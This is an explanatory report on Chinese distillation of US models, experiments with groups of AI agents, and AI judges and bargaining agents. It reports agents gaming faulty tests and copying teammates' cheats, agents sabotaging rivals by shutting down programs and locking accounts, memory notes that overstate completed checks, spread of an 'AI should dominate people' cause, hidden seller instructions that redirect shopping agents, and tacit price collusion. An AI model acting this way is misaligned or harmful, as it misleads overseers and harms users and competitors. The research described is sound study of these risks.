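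Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for a report that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Some of the distillation (training one model on another's output) took place in the open. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, having another OpenAI model translate them, and making 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

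Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is common outside China. OpenAI restricts using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission. At a meeting in July, US officials told Chinese regulators that collecting model output could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against theft, but they made no firm commitments.

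The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies, and that analysts do not regard distillation as the only explanation. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the distilled answers, which a developer could do but accusers outside the company cannot.

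### American data in Chinese models

Some of the data behind Chinese models comes from American vendors that sell it willingly. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge supplies Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, and that access to environments did much to improve both companies' models. If so, some of the progress that US officials attribute to distillation came from purchases.

Estimates of this trade differ widely. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. This is more than 虎嗅网's figure for the whole Chinese budget for advanced data, so the two figures probably cover different kinds of data. Mercor's share of the trade appears small. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), from 观察者网, puts China at about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second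 quarter, and even 2% of the company's revenue for the whole first half would be only about $12 million.

Competitors have criticised Mercor for these sales. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the company's chief executive says Chinese customers now bring in less than 1% of revenue and denies helping anyone copy American models. Mercor nevertheless plans to open an office in Asia and win more Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

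The Republican chairmen of two US House committees treat distillation and data sales as parts of one problem. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) introduces a report from its joint investigation with the House Homeland Security Committee. According to the report, much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and American companies help supply Chinese developers with data. The report recommends penalizing illicit extraction. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, which use Chinese models. They also drew on classified briefings, so the public cannot check all of the evidence.

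Michael McCaul, a Republican member of the House, wants data vendors to choose between US government contracts and customers on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the government could stop sales to those companies under existing law. Dagher points out that the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but has ignored training data.

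A ban on data sales would raise different questions from a ban on distillation. In distillation, the owner of the teacher model objects to the use of its answers. When Surge or Mercor sells data to a Chinese developer, the seller has agreed, and the objection is that the buyer belongs to a rival country. A sales ban would protect American developers' lead, but it could also take work away from the experts who write the data.

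### The complainants' own training data

Anthropic's complaint drew mockery because of how it had obtained some of its own data. In September 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit in which authors accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic also faced a case over collecting content from Reddit. American developers defend their data collection as fair use, a rule in US copyright law that permits some uses without the owner's consent.

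Anthropic's record does not make fraudulent accounts acceptable. The company also raises a safety objection that would apply no matter who owned Claude's answers. It argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The criticism is stronger when a developer claims to own what its model has learned. If Anthropic may learn from a book without asking the author, the only clear reason MiniMax may not learn from Claude is that Claude's users accept terms that forbid it. Most authors whose books are in training data had no such agreement with the developer, so contracts give developers control over their models' answers that many of the people who wrote the training text never had over their writing.

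The kettle repairer is better placed than those authors, having agreed to the work and received a fee. But unless the contract provides for further payment, the repairer earns nothing more when the developer uses the rubric to grade an 80,000th answer or reuses it for the next model.

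## What happens when AI agents work and talk with one another?

Controlled experiments have shown that groups of agents can settle on habits nobody chose and pick up mistakes and cheating from one another, sometimes even when the agents behave well alone. People still shape much of what happens, because they write the agents' instructions and decide how much the agents can see of one another's work. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, people seem to have prompted many of the posts that made the site famous.

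### How agents reach one another

In the simplest arrangement, one agent splits up a job and starts other agents to do the parts. Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code can work this way, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). Agents can also work as equals, editing the same files, posting in a shared chat or forum, or sending private messages. Agents from different companies can connect through the Agent2Agent Protocol. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five arrangements and recommends starting with the simplest one that could work.

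Whatever the channel, one agent's words become part of the text that another agent's model works from, alongside its principal's instructions. A teammate's message can therefore change an agent's behaviour at once, without any training. An error can also appear better supported as more agents rely on it. Suppose several agents maintain the kettle firm's website, and one writes in a shared file that it has tested the payment page when it has tested only half of it. A second agent builds on the page, and a third then sees two teammates treating it as sound.

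Agents built on the same model also tend to do the same thing at the same time. In one experiment for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that began work on a game together chose the same name for their branch, a separate working copy of the code. In another, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all sent constant requests to get their jobs accepted. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

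Working together can help AI agents. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, and they found 266. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as much text. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the code that Anthropic had assigned to the separate agents, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient.

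A group can also do worse than a single agent. In a different test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments, with the decisive facts split among them. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of Anthropic's other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

### Agreeing on a name

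*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents can form a convention without a leader. Groups of 24 agents played a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Agents could see their last five games, but their instructions did not mention a group.

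Every group still settled on a single letter, and so did groups of 200. Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference at the start. The team traced this bias in a simpler version with only two letters, Q and M. In their first game, agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 picked the two about equally often. After failing to match one partner with M and the next with Q, an agent chose M 85% of the time. After failing with Q and then with M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing an agent's first choice would not have revealed differences like this, which added up over many games and pushed groups towards M.

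The team also tested how easily a few agents could overturn a convention. Once a group had agreed on a letter, they added agents that always used the other one. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% (about one agent in a group of 48) to a 67% majority, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%, but these results give designers no single threshold to rely on for agents.

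Barrie and Törnberg question whether agents in such a game really form a convention. They argue that models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known outcome, and that agreement is trivial if agents just repeat whatever worked last time. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that rigid repetition would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. They add that the models, when asked, assumed they were playing with a single partner, and that a committed minority could not have overturned a scripted outcome. The reply makes a good case that the result depends on how the games unfold. It does not settle where each agent's habits come from, and training data is an obvious candidate.

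### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed the rewards and the memory as well. They split a group evenly between two meaningless options, such as "k" and "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of everyone else's choices and picked the option it wanted to support. For nearly all the models, one formula described the result:

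P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

Here m is one option's lead as a share of the group, P is the chance that the next agent picks that option, and tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The team calls β the majority force. If 60 of 100 agents support "k" and 40 support "z", the lead of "k" is 0.2. With β = 0.5, the next agent picks "k" 55% of the time, which is less than its current 60% share, so the lead tends to shrink. With β = 3.75, the next agent picks "k" 82% of the time, and the lead grows. The change from shrinking to growing happens at β = 1.

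Complete agreement takes a stronger majority force (β), roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. The team put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's limit was above 1,000, the largest group they studied. These models are now old, and the team timed agreement among 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents in only one run.

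The prompt called the other agents "all your friends", which might have encouraged conformity, so the team tried other wordings, including one that said only "people". The most advanced models behaved almost identically. The names of the options mattered more, because models strongly preferred "yes" to "no". *Science Advances* published the study in 2026. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo as cautioning that the study does not show agents can work together on complex tasks.

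De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) later studied agents choosing between options that they had views about. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, they added a term for the model's own preference to the formula and tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. When groups of 50 agents built on Google's Gemma 3 started evenly split, they came to favour gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. When 45 of the 50 started with the opposite view, almost every group kept it. But groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up supporting renewables, however they started.

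The same study added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group switched sides on the gender question and stayed there after they were removed, but on energy even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The study describes this as a way for small numbers of hostile agents to push a group into "misaligned" states. That overstates the result, because 35 agents is a lot next to 50, and "misaligned" means only that the group holds a view it would not have reached from an even start.

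Group size can change the outcome too. Flint, Aiello and colleagues found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) that a single Llama agent choosing between the words "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", while groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable. With another pair of words, GPT-4o groups settled on the same word 63% of the time at the smallest size shown and every time at the largest. A company that tested five agents and then deployed 5,000 could therefore see a different result. But the team simulated large groups from the models' measured probabilities instead of running every agent, and all agents in a group used the same model.

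### How cheating spreads

Agents can also copy bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents had to write programs, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. He told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

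Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' programs and see whether they had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating program that had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then changed the contents of the record. The figures below are all for one OpenAI model, but they come from three experiments, so small differences between rows may come from differences in set-up.

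| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An empty record, with no explanation of how acceptance works | 6% |

Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and it also shows the agent a method that works when every honest program fails. The first explanation fits the large effect of the label. The second helps explain why many agents copied a cheat even after the reviewer had caught it. If the second is right, rejecting bad work solves only part of the problem when other agents can still read it.

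The habit also carried over to new tasks. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore disappeared without the old conversation, so restarting agents between tasks could be an easy precaution.

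To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours. He planted one cheater in each network and removed the labels. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some of that gap could arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, which would increase cheating by an agent and its neighbours alike. Vaid's experiments in which he chose what each agent saw avoid this weakness, and in one of them a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. But a planted cheat does not always spread. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

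Honest agents could slow the spread if they spoke up early. When agents could see one cheat that wasn't labelled as such, 61 of 80 cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the tests had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then.

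Models varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that cheating spread in a different set-up. In that study, according to Vaid, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The study also found that small open models led stronger commercial ones to cheat, and that systems that assign work sometimes sent more of it to the cheating agents. A system that rewards apparent success could therefore give the worst agents more influence.

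Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so his percentages do not measure how often cheating spreads in ordinary work. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test found one another and shared ideas, including some about cheating.

### Ideas that agents pass on

Agents can also spread goals unrelated to their work. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a coding project and gave one of them a cause and instructions to spread it. They counted another agent as converted if, at the end, its memory file clearly contained arguments for the cause. When the cause was whale welfare, several agents took it up and began planning a project to preserve whale sounds.

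Harmful causes spread less well. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ideas also spread little when the first agent could reach only one other. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The team had used an automated search to find persuasive versions of each message, so ordinary conversation would probably spread such ideas less. They call the risk real but currently limited.

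### What happened in AI Village

These experiments last a few rounds, and some give agents no memory. AI Village, a project by the research initiative AI Digest, shows what can happen over months. It started with four agents running for two hours a day and now has 27 running for eight. The agents have their own computers and communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. They spend one to three weeks on each goal, such as setting up online stores or reducing global poverty, and sometimes choose their own goals.

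*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) is an outside observer's account of the project. After every 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to save in its memory file, and it shortens the file when it gets too long. In doing so, agents tend to keep their conclusions but drop the doubts attached to them. An agent may later read that it checked a document thoroughly when it had checked only part of it. Sometimes an agent invents a detail to fill a gap, and other agents record it and build on it.

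More record-keeping has not solved this. The agents write onboarding guides but don't point newcomers to them. They often don't search the project's history, although they can, and they relearn lessons already in their own documents.

AI Village has no comparison group, and its models, goals and number of agents have all changed over time, so it can't show how much each contributes to the errors. It is better at revealing problems that a short experiment would miss, such as a memory that becomes less accurate each time an agent summarises it.

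### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where agents could post and people could only watch. Within days, agents appeared to be founding a religion, claiming consciousness and writing manifestos against humanity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents and describes the site as having no human participants.

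That description is hard to defend. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found the site's database open to anyone. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents claimed at the time, an average of about 88 each. People could also post directly under an agent's name.

Li used the timing of agents' posts to try to work out which agents people were steering. The software behind most agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours would score about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours would score 1.3, even though the average gap is the same.

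Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, including the religion and the manifestos. None came from a clearly autonomous agent, and four of the six showed signs of human origin. Four accounts, probably under common control, wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial sample.

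Li's exact percentages may be unreliable, because Li had no posts whose origin was known for certain and 82% of agents had posted too little to classify. An agent's timing could also be irregular for technical reasons. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log every agent in again. Irregular agents dominated the first six hours after the shutdown, which Li takes as confirmation that people were running them. But Li also says that scheduled agents came back before people did, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records alone cannot separate human prompting from agents' own activity. The evidence that people steered a lot of Moltbook is strong, especially given the open database, but the share is uncertain.

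Other studies disagree about how social the agents were. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. But they rarely had sustained exchanges. Li found that agents returned a comment in only about 1% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may have been only a thin imitation of human online life. Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

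### Is it enough to test agents one at a time?

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that a collection of aligned agents does not necessarily behave well as a group. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch, which gives every captain a reason to ignore the next warning. Well-behaved agents could face similar pressure from agents with fewer scruples. Bariach and Law want developers to work as hard on the rules and incentives between agents as on the agents themselves.

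Their essay does not test its argument, but one of Anthropic's experiments supports the second point. Three agents each had to convert the same program into a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Each agent's instruction was reasonable, but they soon began to sabotage one another by shutting down rival programs and locking accounts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most groups of agents running either of two older models ended the conflict by force or never settled it. A person could have spotted the problem by reading all three instructions together, but not by examining each one separately.

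Sceptics can reply that many group effects come from prompts and from using identical models. In Vaid's study, one sentence explaining that programs were accepted if they passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat, even though they could not see any teammate's work. One short warning stopped most of the ideas in the *Mind Viruses* study. The convention experiments all used copies of one model. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude. Epoch AI adds that future agents will probably be trained to work together, so results from today's prompted groups may not last.

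This reply is a good reason not to treat the percentages as general facts about agents. It is a weaker reason to test agents only one at a time, because companies also run many copies of one model with the same prompt. If one sentence can make a mostly honest team cheat, a developer needs to know that before using it. The effect didn't depend entirely on that sentence, though. When Vaid removed it but left the accepted cheat in the record, 68 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 when the sentence was included.

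Training individual agents well still matters, as Bariach and Law accept. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, and a team of such agents would have had little cheating to spread. It is therefore sensible to test the whole arrangement, with the same models, instructions, shared files and number of agents that the developer plans to use. A company can do this for its own agents, but not easily for a marketplace where they will meet agents from hundreds of other companies, whose models and instructions it doesn't know.

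## How do people fare when AI systems judge and bargain with one another?

In experiments, people who do their own writing tend to lose out when a model chooses between their text and a model's. AI agents can find their users good deals, but people with weaker agents get worse prices and may not notice. Shoppers can also pay more when sellers leave pricing to AI, because pricing agents can keep prices high without any agreement. Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and many of the models in them are now old.

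### When a model chooses between human and AI writing

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models choose between two items when the only difference is whether a person or a model wrote the description. The study used 109 products from a shopping site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plots. Five models, including GPT-4, each wrote a new version of every text. The same models then chose between the human and AI versions when deciding which product, paper or film to recommend. The study presented each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

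The models might usually choose the AI text because it is better, rather than because they are biased. To test this, the team asked 13 research assistants to make the same choices without knowing who had written what. If people chose the AI versions as often as the models did, quality could explain the models' choices.

| Text | AI writer | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
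|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film plots | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film plots | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The product results are the strongest evidence of bias. They show the largest gap between people and models, and the AI writers worked from a list of features taken from the original description, so both versions drew on much the same facts. The film results are harder to interpret because the AI writers got only a title and a year, so their plots could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

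The human baseline is the weakest part of the study, because only six assistants judged each kind of text and they were not spending their own money. Careless human writing is unlikely to explain the gap, though. Responding to critics in *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out that online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put great effort into their abstracts.

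The models' habit of choosing by position could also hide part of the bias. Suppose a model takes the first text 80% of the time, whatever it says, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. Across both orders, its overall rate would be

½ × 80% + 90% × 20% = 58%

which looks like a mild preference even though the model nearly always favours AI text when it pays attention to the content.

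Laurito and colleagues warn that this bias could force people to pay for a good AI writing tool to get fair treatment. They also could not tell whether the models react to human writing in general or to signs of a writer's class, race or nationality. If the latter, the people least able to afford such tools might face the strongest bias.

### Do models prefer their own writing or any model's?

One AI-written kettle description would appeal to every shopper's agent if models prefer the same writing, but the seller would need to know which model an agent runs on if each model preferred its own.

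*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this with data from the AI–AI bias study, comparing how often models chose AI text over human text when the AI text was their own and when it was another model's.

| Text | Chose own text over a person's | Chose another model's text over a person's |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| Film plots | 67.4% | 62.0% |

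None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. Across all three kinds of text, the estimated preference for a model's own writing is 1.9 percentage points, and the analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points. The models therefore seem to share a general preference for AI writing. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result matters to that business, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public data.

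For AI judges that score answers, as they do in post-training, the studies Żatuchin reviews give mixed results on whether the judges favour their own answers. In one study, which used pairs of equally good answers, eight of 20 judges favoured their own and nine marked them down. In another, only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference survived a stricter test. Some of the preference is also deserved, since strong judges often prefer their own answers to checkable questions because those answers are right.

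Style accounts for much of the remaining self-preference. In one study, rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half, so rewriting is also a possible remedy. Several studies found that judges favour answers from models in their own family, typically by 3 to 12 points. A related judge may also pass on hidden traits, which gives developers a second reason to choose a judge from another family.

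### AI screening of job applicants

Many applicants now use a model to write their résumés, and many employers use one to read them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each one, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's and chose the one it judged stronger.

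The researchers measured bias as the chance that a model chose its own summary minus the chance that it chose the applicant's. After they adjusted for features such as length and tone, GPT-4o had a bias of 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the applicant's about 9%. The other large models had biases of 67 points or more, while the smallest model had none.

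These adjustments cannot capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked 18 people to compare summaries. All three models tested this way consistently chose their own summary, even when people thought the applicant's was better.

The models favoured their own writing much less when the alternative came from another model. After the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 to 15.5 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. When the researchers used people's judgements as the measure of quality, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's.

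To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each round, a model chose four résumés from ten, a human version and an AI version for each of five candidates. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The researchers present this as an advantage for applicants who use the same model as the employer. But the screening model wrote every AI summary in the simulation, so applicants who used a different model might have gained just as much.

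The researchers also tested two remedies. In one, they told the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they added two small models with little or no bias and let the majority decide.

| Judge | Bias with no remedy | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 points | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 | 29 |

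The vote worked better, but some of the drop in bias may not come from better judgment. Two extra judges that each tossed a coin would cut the bias in half, because they would overrule the main judge a quarter of the time whichever summary it chose. GPT-4o's bias would fall from 82 points to 41. The actual panels cut the bias by more than half, but the bias figures don't measure whether they picked better summaries. An employer would need to check this before relying on a vote.

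Similar problems could arise in scientific publishing, where, as Xu and colleagues note, journals and conferences are starting to try AI-assisted peer review. The AI–AI bias study gives a rough idea of the risk: models chose GPT-4's abstracts 17 percentage points more often than people did, though people liked them too. An editor who used a model to sort submissions by abstract could therefore put authors who write their own at a disadvantage. Reviewing a full paper also involves checking its methods and results, and choosing between two abstracts is a poor test of how well a model would do that.

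### Do shopping agents find good deals?

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested this in a simulated market that Microsoft built for research. In one version, 100 agents shopped for invented customers, each looking for particular dishes and features such as outdoor seating, while 300 other agents represented Mexican restaurants. The agents searched, asked questions, made offers and paid. The team measured each customer's gain as

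gain = value of the order × fit − price paid

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the dishes. If a meal costs $11 on average, it is worth $22 to the customer, so a customer who pays $10 for it at a suitable restaurant gains $12, while one who pays $10 at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating loses $10.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, agents built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did less well with ordinary keyword search, but the leading commercial models still did better than simply buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, so asking restaurants about their other features was worth the effort.

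When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gain fell by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few restaurants, and the longer list seems to have made them worse at choosing which ones to contact.

The agents also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. They took it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never took the third. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but it costs the customer money when a better one arrives later. It also gives sellers a reason to invest in faster replies instead of better food or lower prices. A marketplace might reduce the problem by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together.

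Some agents were easy to deceive. The team had restaurants advertise false awards, invent customer reviews or hide instructions to the buying agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks. GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and they often sent all of their payments to the dishonest seller when its description contained hidden instructions.

### How a stronger agent changes the split

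Finding the right seller is only part of a purchase. The two sides also have to agree on a price, and one side's gain is then the other's loss. The shopper in the kettle example would pay up to $40. Suppose the seller would accept anything from $30. A deal at any price between the two creates a total gain of $10, known as the surplus, and the price decides who gets it:

shopper's gain = $40 − price

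seller's gain = price − $30

| Agents | Price | Shopper's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong | $35 | $5 | $5 |
| Seller's agent stronger | $38 | $2 | $8 |
| Shopper's agent stronger | $32 | $8 | $2 |
| No deal | none | $0 | $0 |

When the seller has the stronger agent, the price is only 9% higher than with equal agents, but the shopper's gain falls by 60%. A shopper who asked for a kettle for less than $40 and got one for $38 may not notice this loss, because they do not know that the seller would have accepted $30.

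Anthropic found a similar pattern in Project Deal, in which Claude models traded employees' belongings. Alongside the real market, the company ran three simulated copies with the same people and items. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

People whose agents ran on Opus made about two more deals each than people whose agents ran on Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic notes that the averages may overstate the difference in bargaining skill, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

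On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight participants could also compare a set of deals Opus had made for them with a set Haiku had made, without knowing which was which. Seventeen preferred the Opus set and 11 the Haiku set, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the sample is too small to rule out that some of them noticed a difference.

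Nobody lost money by having a weaker agent, because people exchanged goods only on the basis of the real market, where every agent used Opus. The participants were also colleagues who had each received $100 to spend, so they had less reason to examine every price than strangers would have had.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help much either. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices. After accounting for that, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit for sellers, and buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay less. If this holds in other markets, shoppers won't be able to make up for a weak agent with better instructions, although Anthropic mentions a 2025 study in which instructions did affect results.

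People can benefit from using agents even when the agents are unequal in strength. A shopper who gains $2 is better off than one whose deal never happens. In addition, 46% of the participants said they would pay for a service like this.

### How prices can rise without an agreement

The shoppers discussed so far could each bargain. In many shops, though, sellers set the price, and competition keeps it low. Sellers would all earn more if they all kept their prices high, but each could earn even more for a while by undercutting the rest.

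*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers of similar products. The table scales the prices so that each item costs the seller $20.

| What the sellers do | Profit per 100 potential customers |
|---|---|
| All charge the competitive price, about $27 | $163 each |
| All charge the price that is best for them as a group, about $41 | $402 each |
| One cuts its price to $30 while the others stay at $41 | $684 for that seller, $157 for each of the others |

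A seller that cuts its price from $41 to $30 earns an extra $282 in the first round. If the others then cut their prices and everyone ends up at $27, the first seller earns $684 + $163 + $163 = $1,010 over three rounds, compared with $1,206 if it had stayed at $41. A seller that expects this response has a reason to keep its price high, even if it has never communicated with the others. Customers lose because some pay more and others stop buying. About 2% of potential customers buy nothing at the competitive price, compared with 24% at the high price.

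*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would collude when setting prices. Two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating or retaliating. The agents could not communicate, but each saw the prices both had charged.

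Prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the instructions affected how far above. When the instructions repeated that the agent should not do anything to harm profits, the firms' profits came close to what a single owner of both could have made. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

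The agents' written plans suggest why. Some agents wrote about avoiding a price war, so the researchers tested whether such plans affected prices. They returned to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. This raised prices by about 5% of the largest markup that would benefit the two firms together. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by a similar amount.

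The agents also tended to follow each other's prices. With the first version of the instructions, when one firm cut its price by $1, the other tended to cut its own by about 10 cents in the next round, and the effect faded over several rounds. This is a mild form of the punishment that makes undercutting less attractive.

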